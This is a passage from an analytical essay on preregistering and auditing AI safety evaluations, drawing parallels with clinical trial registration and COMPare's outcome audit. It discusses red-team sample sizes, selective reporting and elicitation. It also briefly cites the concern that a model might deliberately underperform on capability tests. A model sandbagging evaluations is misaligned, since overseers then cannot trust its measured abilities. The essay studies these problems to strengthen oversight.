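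A reviewer can learn about unreported evaluations without being certain of finding them all. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a company allocates its computing power, along with governance records and staff interviews. These could reveal an evaluation because running one uses computing power, and somebody usually writes to colleagues about the result. If a reviewer found forty runs of a virology test in the logs and one score in the system card, it could ask about the other thirty-nine. The FDA similarly cannot prove that a company has told it about every trial, but hospitals and ethics committees make hiding one risky. Logs are weaker evidence because the developer controls them.

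The reviewer would also need to decide what counts as an evaluation. A trial is easy to identify because it has a protocol and a first patient, but engineers test a model constantly while they build it. Many of those thirty-nine runs might be broken scripts, half-finished prompts or checks on versions that nobody meant to release. Counting all of them would exaggerate the problem, much as counting every time point can in a trial. A sensible rule might cover only completed runs on versions close to release, in the risk areas listed in the framework. Mandatory preregistration would settle the definition in advance, but until it exists, the reviewer has to choose a definition and state it.

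In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. This is right about the hardest questions. The FDA's reviewers could call a trial negative because its protocol had named one primary outcome and one analysis, but there is no agreed basis for such a verdict on a test of whether a model would undermine its overseers. Counting test runs and published scores is easier, because a reviewer does not have to know which score best reflects the danger to report that a developer ran a test twelve times and published one score.

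A count of attempts would also be much easier to publish than the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Competitors could learn a lot from a description of a training method or a table of internal scores, but very little from a count. The reviewer could print the count beside each headline result in a system card and keep the details confidential. Readers could then treat a score from a single attempt differently from one selected from twelve.

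## When finding no danger is the favourable result

A drug company usually hopes that its trial will show an effect. If it enrols too few patients or measures them carelessly, it will probably miss a real benefit and lose money. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, since a worrying result can mean extra safeguards and a later launch. Asking too few questions or writing poor prompts can therefore help the developer, which will probably miss a real danger and can then release the model.

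An outcome audit would give a perfect score to a developer that promised six evaluations, ran all six badly and published six reassuring results. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gives an example from Meta, which had used low scores on hacking tests to rule out dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests were too weak to show that it wasn't.

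Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the incentive from inside a company. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's framework. Because the old version implied a pause if a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, however.

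This testimony comes from an employee who was arguing for a policy change, so it can't settle whether the calls were reasonable. It does show that the pressure is more than an outsider's guess, and Williams and Freund list the same incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest about risk now that a bad conclusion no longer triggers a pause. That is plausible, but a bad conclusion can still delay a developer's work and lose it customers.

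### Medical trials with the same problem

Sponsors also prefer to find nothing when a trial looks for harms. Most trials are large enough to test their primary outcome but too small to reveal a rare side effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recalls that early drug approvals relied on the absence of visible harm in small trials, and names thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, among the failures that followed. Researchers record fewer problems when they wait for patients to mention them than when they ask about each one. They can also obscure a harm by filing it under a vague label, as happened with suicidality in Study 329.

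The closest parallel is the non-inferiority trial, which compares a new drug with an established one to show that the new drug is at most slightly worse. Researchers mainly use this design when it would be unethical to give patients a placebo. They set a margin in advance, say five percentage points in the cure rate, and must show that the new drug's true shortfall is very likely smaller than this margin.

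Under this rule, a small trial no longer helps the sponsor. Suppose 80% of patients recover on each drug. With 100 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 11 points either way, so the new drug could still be much more than five points worse, and the trial fails. With 1,000 per group, the interval extends only 3.5 points, and the trial succeeds.

The margin does not protect against a badly run trial. If patients in both groups forget their pills, or never had the disease, the two drugs will look alike. *Non-inferiority trials*, a systematic review of reports in major medical journals, warns that poor quality can lead to false claims of non-inferiority in this way. Hiding the treatment from the person who judges the results is normally a strong safeguard, but it may not help here. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority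 trials* points out that an assessor who favours the new drug can give every patient a similar score.

Most non-inferiority trials succeed. In *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, 82% of 88 trials claimed non-inferiority, and industry had sponsored most of the 88. Companies tend to test drugs they expect to work, so the high success rate alone doesn't show that the trials were weak. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* found a similar success rate for cancer drugs, 78%, and no link between success and industry funding. But it included only 12 industry-funded trials, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

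The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines "assay sensitivity" as a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. Under FDA regulations in place since 1985, researchers who claim that two drugs are similar should assess whether their study could have detected a difference, because similar results can mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The guidance gives no advice on using non-inferiority trials to assess safety. But the same reasoning applies to AI evaluations, where a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

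Testers could use a positive control to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the test missed it. They would run the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and report how often they detected it. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

They would also need to know how often the procedure produces a harmful result from an acceptable model. Suppose testers get a harmful result in 90% of attempts on a dangerous model and 10% of attempts on an acceptable one. An attempt that finds nothing is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model, so it is good evidence that the model is acceptable. If the testers get a harmful result from the acceptable model 85% of the time, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as likely with that model, and a single attempt is weak evidence.

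### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose testers try n times to get past a model's safeguards, and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 100 attempts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and a determined attacker can make far more than 100.

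| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The third row uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and the fourth uses the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 clean attempts to reach the standard of the last row. Kaur concludes that developers should stop citing clean benchmark results as proof of safety for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

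Kaur also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports that rejection for common failures. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to complete 520 tests without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely to do so.

Developers often compare a new model with the previous one, which takes even more data. With 520 prompts per model, a test has only a 23% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer that finds "no significant increase" in harmful answers may therefore have used too few prompts to detect one, like a drug company that claims two drugs are equal after a trial with 100 patients per group.

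The attempts also have to be independent, but they rarely are. Testers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one tends to refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 100 attempts carry about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3% to roughly 5.5%.

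Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how reporting can hide how often a model gives harmful responses. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that the rate per response matters more to users, since they receive responses, and that nobody can calculate it from the card. In nine developer disclosures from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and attempts.

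A developer can remove the advantage of a small sample by borrowing the non-inferiority rule. It would promise to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below, say, 1%, rather than promise that testers will find no failures. One hundred attempts without a failure would not be enough to show this, but 299 would. The rule addresses only sample size, because testers who use weak attacks could still make thousands of attempts without finding a failure.

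### Choosing among test settings

Developers can also test a model in several ways and report only the most reassuring result. Suppose a model is dangerous, and five independent tests, with different prompts or tools, each have a 0.7 probability of detecting the danger. A developer that committed to one test in advance would have a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer ran all five, the chance that at least one missed it would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and the developer could report that one alone. The same calculation applies to trials with many outcomes, except that the risk there is a false positive rather than a false negative. Tests of the same model tend to agree, so the real figure would probably lie between 30% and 83%.

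If the developer had to report the worst result instead, it would miss the danger only when all five settings failed to detect it, which happens 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). However, this rule would also produce more false alarms. If each setting wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, at least one of the five will do so 23% of the time.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much the software around a model affects its safety score. The main experiment followed a publicly registered plan and covered six leading models from early 2026, with 60,112 scored answers. Splitting each question into parts and giving them to separate copies of the model lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 percentage points, probably in part because most copies no longer saw the multiple-choice options.

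Gringras then asked five of the models the same questions in two formats, multiple-choice and open-ended. The average safety scores for bias, truthfulness and sycophancy were about 5 to 20 points higher with open-ended questions. On sycophancy, the choice of format even changed which model came first:

| Model | Non-sycophantic answers, multiple-choice | Non-sycophantic answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
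| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 75% |

OpenAI and Anthropic could each have picked a format in which its own model did best. The formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap does not show that the models behaved more safely when they answered freely. This second experiment was not part of the registered plan, although Gringras fixed its design before collecting data.

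The choice of scoring method alone could reverse a result. Gringras compared a scorer that searched for refusal keywords with a language model acting as judge. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. For example, a 14-point fall for DeepSeek's model became a rise of about 4 points when the judge scored it.

Gringras listed 29 choices in the registered plan that an analyst could make differently. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million combinations. Most would hardly matter, and the harmful effect of splitting up questions appeared in 249 of the 256 combinations used to test it. But a reader who sees one number in a system card cannot tell whether that number would be equally stable.

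The plan made mistakes visible, though it did not prevent them. One registered set of questions turned out to test knowledge about AI instead of sycophancy, so Gringras kept it as a control and declared a replacement. An earlier version of the paper used the keyword scorer, contrary to the plan, and the final version returned to the planned judge.

None of this research covered dangerous abilities such as help with weapons, and scores for those abilities may not move by the same amount. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. The main finding held with that model excluded, but an independent repeat would be worthwhile.

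The best evidence on dangerous abilities concerns the number of attempts a model gets at each task. Stein-Perlman reports that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills when Google DeepMind first gave it one attempt per task, and about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several. Neither figure is wrong, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time on one try will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Several attempts are the better measure if a user can easily recognise a good answer, but one attempt may be fairer if a failed try would injure or expose the user.

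### Details to fix before testing

Suppose a developer wants to test whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a biological weapon. Its plan would have to settle five details:

| Detail | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | "Extensive testing" | 600 requests from 60 templates, with one response each |
| Elicitation | "Strong attacks" | Named attack methods and a fixed number of hours, tried first on a model known to be vulnerable |
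| Model version | "The model" | The exact release version, with safeguards on, and the same version with safeguards off |
| Scoring | "Harmful responses" | Two experts apply a written rubric, and partial help counts as a failure |
| Decision rule | "Acceptable risk" | No release unless the 95% upper bound is below 1% |

With a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the 600 requests would provide as much information as about 316 independent ones, so a clean run would just meet the 1% limit.

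Testers need results from a model both with and without its safeguards, because a refusal can look like inability. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most developers reported only one of the two. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. On the knowledge scores alone, the two models would have looked equally risky.

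Developers most often leave out the decision rule. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests. Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI did not explain why these results fell short of its threshold or what result would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI may well have been right, since a model can answer hard questions without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But readers could not check its judgement, and without a stated rule OpenAI could have drawn the same conclusion from almost any score.

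The rule also has to cover inconclusive results. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, and Gallagher says this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Under that reading, the lack of a good test counts in favour of release.

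Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had waited for that evidence, it would not have added the safeguards by then. A plan should therefore state whether the developer has to show that a model is safe or someone has to show that it is dangerous.

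In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind a reassuring result. One assumption is that the testers brought out everything the model can do. They think a developer might be able to justify this assumption when the risk is misuse, by giving its testers more access than any attacker would have, including access to versions without safety training. They see no way yet to justify it when the model might cause harm on its own, because such a model could deliberately do badly on the test. A positive control would not solve this, because it only shows that testers can find an ability in a model that isn't hiding it.

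## Registering AI evaluations in advance

A developer can fix an evaluation's sample size, scoring and decision rule before running it, but outsiders gain little if the plan stays internal. Preregistration means publishing or depositing a dated plan before anyone knows the results. It would give auditors of AI safety reports a plan for a specific test of a specific model, which they usually lack.

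### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a step-by-step procedure for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. The team tried the procedure on six cases, including *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), in which researchers searched for prompts that would make OpenAI's GPT-3 state obvious falsehoods.

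| Stage | What evaluators do | The GPT-3 example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | State the purpose and what would count as success | Raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70%, using varied prompts |
| Design | Choose and justify the tests and the analysis | Label 20,000 sentences as true, false or neither, train a classifier on the labels, and use it to train a program that writes prompts |
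| Plan | Set out the steps, timetable and resources | Six months of work |
| Preregistration | Deposit everything so far, with a date | None |
| Execution | Run pilots, then the full test, and record any changes | 100 prompts from the program and 100 ordinary ones |
| Analysis | Carry out the planned analysis and measure uncertainty | 74% false with the program's prompts and 30% with ordinary ones, with no margin of error |
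| Reporting | Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan, and file the report beside it | A paper and code, but no plan to compare them with |

Carro and colleagues filled in this example from the finished paper and acknowledge that they may have misinterpreted some details, so nobody is known to have set the 70% target in advance. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on 74% is about nine percentage points, so the true rate could be below 70%. Success also required varied prompts, but the researchers had no measure of variety. An auditor could not check that goal, just as COMPare could not be sure what "glycaemic control" meant.

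The measured rate also depended on who labelled the classifier's training data. When the researchers used ChatGPT's labels instead of people's, the rate was 76%, but the outputs tended to be toxic text or strings of nonsense. A plan that named human labels as the main measure would have established in advance which rate to treat as the main result.

A system card covers only the last of these stages. Carro and colleagues found that recent cards from some of the largest developers contain very little about why the developer chose particular tests, or whether it ran others and left them out. Whoever writes a card already knows the scores, which may influence even an honest choice of what to include. Under PREP-Eval, the developer would file the list of tests first and later explain any differences from it.

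PREP-Eval is weakest at the analysis stage. It lets evaluators explore the data, revise the analysis and then decide which data points to exclude, provided they document this. COMPare would count these as declared changes, but readers have reason to be wary of an exclusion rule that evaluators wrote after seeing the data.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that requires researchers to state their exclusion rules in the original plan. They must also give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the model and prompt they will use for any automated scoring, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro designed the template for experiments that treat models like participants in a psychology study, but most of it would suit safety tests.

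To show why the details matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring in 2,430 different ways. Anchoring is the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

### A sample entry

The hypothetical entry below combines these ideas for a test of whether a model can hack into computer networks.

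| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Filed 3 March; testing starts 10 March |
| Model | Model X, snapshot of 1 March, without safeguards |
| Test | 100 simulated company networks, never published |
| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools, prompts attached in full, ten attempts per network with eight hours for each |
| Primary outcome | Share of networks where at least one attempt reaches the target server |
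| Secondary outcomes | The same share counting only the first attempt; the same share with safeguards on |
| Refusals and crashes | Repeat a crashed attempt once; if the model refuses all ten attempts, count the network as breached |
| Positive control | A model trained for hacking, which breached 60 networks in a pilot, must breach at least 50 |
| Decision rule | Below the capability threshold only if the 95% upper bound on the primary outcome is under 10%; any other result counts as reaching it |
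| Earlier runs | 14 versions of the prompt, all on the previous model |
| Report due | In the system card, within 30 days of release, with the number of runs and any changes |

If the networks are independent, the decision rule allows at most four breaches, because the upper bound is about 9% with four breaches and just over 10% with five.

Suppose the system card reports that Model X breached 3% of the networks on its first attempt but omits the other nine attempts. This would look reassuring to a reader who hadn't seen the registry entry. The entry shows that the developer replaced the primary outcome, the ten-attempt figure, with a secondary one, and the missing figure might be far above the limit.

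### Registered studies so far

Gringras, whose study of test conditions followed a registered plan, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. There are a few exceptions. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

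The most informative example is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants used harmless materials to work on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus.

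The team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a public site for study plans, before participants started. It registered a separate analysis plan during the trial, before the analysts knew who had used AI. The team also registered in advance the times at which it would take numbers from a public random-number service to assign participants to groups, so outsiders can check that nobody chose a convenient grouping.

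The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues declared several changes to the plan. They replaced the statistical test because so few people had succeeded. They also lowered the passing threshold for the amount of virus to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original threshold.

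The second change matters more because it redefined part of the primary outcome after the trial had ended. But the team made the change before learning who had used AI, and they explained it in the paper, so an outcome audit would count it as correct reporting.

The plan also limited what the team could present as its main result. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. If the team had been free to choose its primary outcome after seeing the results, it could have chosen this one.

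However, the main result is one an AI developer would welcome, and the trial was too small to support it firmly. The team had expected 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Readers can judge this because the team published its assumptions. In an analysis it labelled as unplanned, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

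The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for part of this trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Employees of six developers helped design the trial, although the funders had no authority over the design.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, followed a registered plan and lists its deviations from that plan. The paper states that the plan was registered before the preprint was posted, but this alone does not show that it was registered before the results were known.

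All of these plans came from academics, independent researchers or a government institute. An auditor of system cards would need similar plans from developers for the pre-release tests of their own models.

### Proposals for a registry

Vaccaro wants AI conferences, journals and funders to press researchers to register their evaluations in advance, as medical journals did with clinical trials. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and argues for a mandate. Either approach could work for academic papers but not for system cards, which need no editor's approval.

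*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible substitute for the journal editor. Governments would keep national registries of the most capable models. Developers would have to register each model before deployment, describe their evaluations and results, and check the entry twice a year. Businesses would have to check that any model they use is registered, so a developer that failed to register would lose customers as well as pay a fine.

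Developers would describe their evaluations in this registry only after running them, so it would reveal an unregistered model but not an omitted test. Governments could fix that by adding an earlier filing that lists planned tests. But McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be largely confidential, so outsiders might not be able to compare the two filings.

Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*. Organisations would register new products and major updates, and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. High-risk systems would have to meet safety thresholds fixed in advance. The one-page proposal does not specify what an entry would contain, and an outcome audit depends on those details.

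*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a stricter approach, for a possible future ban on certain kinds of research. High-risk organisations would file their research plans with a verification authority, and software could do much of the screening. Working without a registered plan would itself be a violation. If the same rule applied to evaluations, an inspector who found an unregistered test in a company's logs could treat it as a breach without having to show that the result was important.

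Other researchers have focused on the content of plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for studies like the biology trial. It warns about control groups that secretly use AI and about models that change partway through a study. Hong and colleagues faced both problems. Four people in the internet group reported occasional AI use, and the AI group received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. The guidelines also set a p-value threshold of 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims about cause and effect. The difference between the groups in growing cells had a p-value of 0.025, so it would not meet this standard.

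A registry would also need consistent names for tests, or nobody could match plans to results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that traces more than 100,000 published results to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring method. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. The tool records published results and leaves advance commitments to preregistration systems, so it would complement a registry well.

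### Objections to registration

Models and tests change so fast that a detailed plan may soon be out of date. But a registry entry, unlike a safety framework, covers one test and only has to be ready before that test starts. It can also include instructions for foreseeable problems. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to using harder questions from a backup set if a pilot model gets more than 90% right.

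*Reproducibility* acknowledges that registration can add stress and make projects longer, although researchers generally recommend it. Carro and colleagues consider PREP-Eval poorly suited to very short deadlines and to routine tests with settled methods. A developer could file one standing plan for each routine test and add only the model and date each time the test is run.

Developers could also satisfy a registration rule with vague entries, as some drug companies did in the early trial registries. Accepting only numbers in the fields for attempts and cut-off scores can help. But someone still has to check whether phrases like "expert-level prompting" mean anything and return the inadequate entries. Trial registries still contain some vague entries after twenty years, and an AI registry probably would too.

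Published tests can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then score well without having the ability being tested, or may learn to give safe answers only to the test questions. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test sets private and control access to them. The registry entry could then give the test's name, size and scoring method without revealing any questions.

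A developer can also register its plan after a private run, a harder problem that Bak-Coleman and colleagues raised about public plans in general. In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot runs and confirm that they have not started collecting data. Vaccaro admits that researchers can lie about this, but thinks a written record makes lying riskier. Public comment may also help because, as Carro and colleagues point out, someone who has already finished the study will struggle to make changes that reviewers request. The best check would be for a reviewer with inside access, such as METR at Anthropic, to compare the filing date with the date of the first run in the company's logs.

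Some researchers doubt that registration is worthwhile when anyone can repeat an experiment cheaply. Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost is the reason to register, because it lets researchers run many versions of an experiment and report only one. The objection is even weaker for dangerous-capability tests, which outsiders usually cannot repeat because they lack access to the version of the model without safeguards.

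### Sealed and delayed entries

Publishing some plans would be unsafe or commercially damaging. A plan for a biology test might identify the steps at which novices usually fail, and a plan for testing an unreleased model might show competitors what the model can do. The developer could seal such a plan, fixing its contents and date without making it public.

The simplest method is to deposit the plan with a regulator. Officials can check that it is specific, compare it with the later report and announce whether the two match. The EU's AI Office already receives frameworks and Model Reports, so it could plausibly do this. The public would have to trust the regulator's comparison until the plan was published.

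The alternative requires less trust. The developer publishes only a cryptographic hash of the plan, the same kind of code that can show whether someone has altered a framework file. Nobody can practically work out the plan from the hash. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text has not changed.

A competitor could still guess a short plan. If only a few thousand combinations of test, sample size and cut-off are plausible, the competitor could calculate the code for each and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before calculating its code.

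A more serious weakness is that a developer could publish codes for twenty plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results. The registry should therefore give every sealed entry a public number, a general subject such as "cybersecurity" and an opening date. Readers could then see how many plans the developer had filed and which ones it had failed to open.

US law already allows delayed publication of registrations for some medical device trials. Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, a company testing a device that the FDA has never approved or cleared has to register the trial. Unless the company agrees to earlier posting, ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the entry private until the FDA approves or clears the device, then publishes it within 30 days. This protects the company's plans during development while preserving a dated record.

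If the device never reaches the market, however, the entry may never become public. An AI registry that copied this rule would hide tests of models that a company used internally but never released. The registry could avoid this by publishing each entry when the model was released or after a fixed period, perhaps a year, whichever came first. If part of a plan was still dangerous by then, the developer could redact that part and say why.

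### Software that compares plans with reports

Registration achieves little if nobody reads the entries. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about a third of medical journals' reviewers had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. The RegCheck software is free and is intended to make comparing registrations with published papers much quicker than it was for COMPare's coders.

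The user uploads a plan and a paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software divides both documents into short passages and finds the ones most relevant to each item. A language model judges whether the paper deviates from the plan, matches it, or contains too little evidence to tell. It judges each item separately by default, so a mistake on one does not influence the next. The report quotes the passages beside each judgement so a person can check it.

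Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The plan's primary outcome is the average change in HbA1c, the blood-sugar measure, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below 7%. RegCheck marks this as a deviation. It also marks the sample size, because the trial enrolled 212 people instead of the planned 300. The paper explains that recruitment was slow, so COMPare would have accepted the smaller sample as a declared change.

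The planned secondary outcome, body weight, does not appear in the paper. RegCheck returns "insufficient evidence" because the result might be in an appendix the user did not upload. This caution is sensible, but missing results are the most important thing for an outcome audit to find, and a person would still have to search the other documents before recording this one as missing.

Cummins and colleagues have not yet published accuracy figures for RegCheck, but their impression from extensive testing is that it is generally very accurate and sometimes catches deviations that team members had missed. They plan to measure whether it agrees with human coders as often as the coders agree with each other. In one test of a narrower task, spotting changes between versions of a registry entry, language models got around nine in ten judgements right. At that rate, a sheet with 40 outcomes would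 contain about four errors. That is far too many for letters like those COMPare sent to journals, but acceptable for deciding where a person should look first.

An auditor could apply the same approach to AI by choosing items such as the model version, number of attempts, scoring rule and threshold. The auditor should pick a language model that the audited developer did not make. RegCheck can also run entirely on a user's own computers, so a regulator could check sealed plans without sending them to an outside company. Developers could run the check themselves before publishing a system card and declare any changes they had forgotten.

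## What happens after a discrepancy is found

Cheaper checking would help auditors find more discrepancies, but COMPare's experience suggests that getting anyone to act on them is harder. The team sent journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with a discrepancy. It kept to each journal's deadline and word limit. Goldacre and colleagues followed the letters for a year:

| Journal | Letters sent | Published | How the journal published them |
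|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 5 | Online at once, two of them later in print |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 | Online at once |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 | |
| *Lancet* | 20 | 16 | In print, after 150 days on average |
| NEJM | 20 | 0 | |
| **All** | **58** | **23 (40%)** | **Median delay 99 days** |

Whether a letter was published depended mostly on the journal. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them, while the other three journals published 23 of 27, although the team had written all the letters from similar templates.

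Even a published letter seldom led to a correction. The *BMJ* formally corrected a trial of computerised therapy, but did not correct a different trial with similar discrepancies. *Annals* corrected a statement that a protocol was available on request, after COMPare asked for the protocol and was refused. The journals issued no other formal corrections to the 58 trials.

*The Lancet* gives readers two weeks to send a letter about a paper, but took more than six months to publish some of COMPare's. Doctors probably read a trial most in those first months. A similar delay would be worse for a system card, because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in early September, so a correction to GPT-5.6's system card that took 99 days would have reached readers after GPT-6 Astra was out.

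### How editors and researchers replied

*JAMA*'s editors told the team halfway through the project that its letters were repetitive and too vague. The team cut the repetition and listed every misreported outcome in its remaining letters, but *JAMA* published none of these letters and did not reply again. *JAMA* and *NEJM* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome. This is a weak excuse, since papers in the five journals reported an average of five undeclared new outcomes per trial, and one sentence is enough to say that some results are missing.

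Several editors thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that errors in registry entries were "more of an issue for the individuals overseeing the trial registries". *The Lancet* printed the researchers' replies beside most of the letters but never gave its own view, even when COMPare asked for one.

The *Annals* editors posted the same warning under four of COMPare's five comments, telling readers not to rely on its assessments and adding that the comments did not "merit a response". COMPare thought this discouraged researchers from answering, which the editors later said they had not intended. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit their protocols for publication with every trial, a change the journal said it had planned before COMPare complained. The new rule would let outsiders check a trial report against its protocol, which had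 been impossible for all five *Annals* trials in the audit.

Researchers were more willing to engage than editors. In their companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues count replies from 20 research teams to the 23 published letters, and judge that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some of those judgements are open to dispute, because Goldacre and colleagues were assessing answers to their own criticism. For example, the PATHWAY-2 team, who tested drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure, gave much the same reply as the ATLAS team. They said they had fixed their outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. That defence has some merit, even though the trial's paper did not mention the change in outcomes.

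Other errors are easier to verify. One team wrote that it would publish its missing cost results later, "as stated in the headline paper", but the paper contained no such statement. Another said that registries often lack space for details of secondary outcomes, but registries set no limit on them. Some researchers changed the subject. The PATHWAY-2 team, for example, pointed out that its 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on the trial.

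Journal editors have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to publish a letter about a misreported trial, because the letter is also a complaint about their own editing. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that journals publish online every letter that meets a basic standard, as the *BMJ* does. They are less sure about an outside appeals body, which could be slow and open to abuse by interest groups.

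### Late trial results and the FDA

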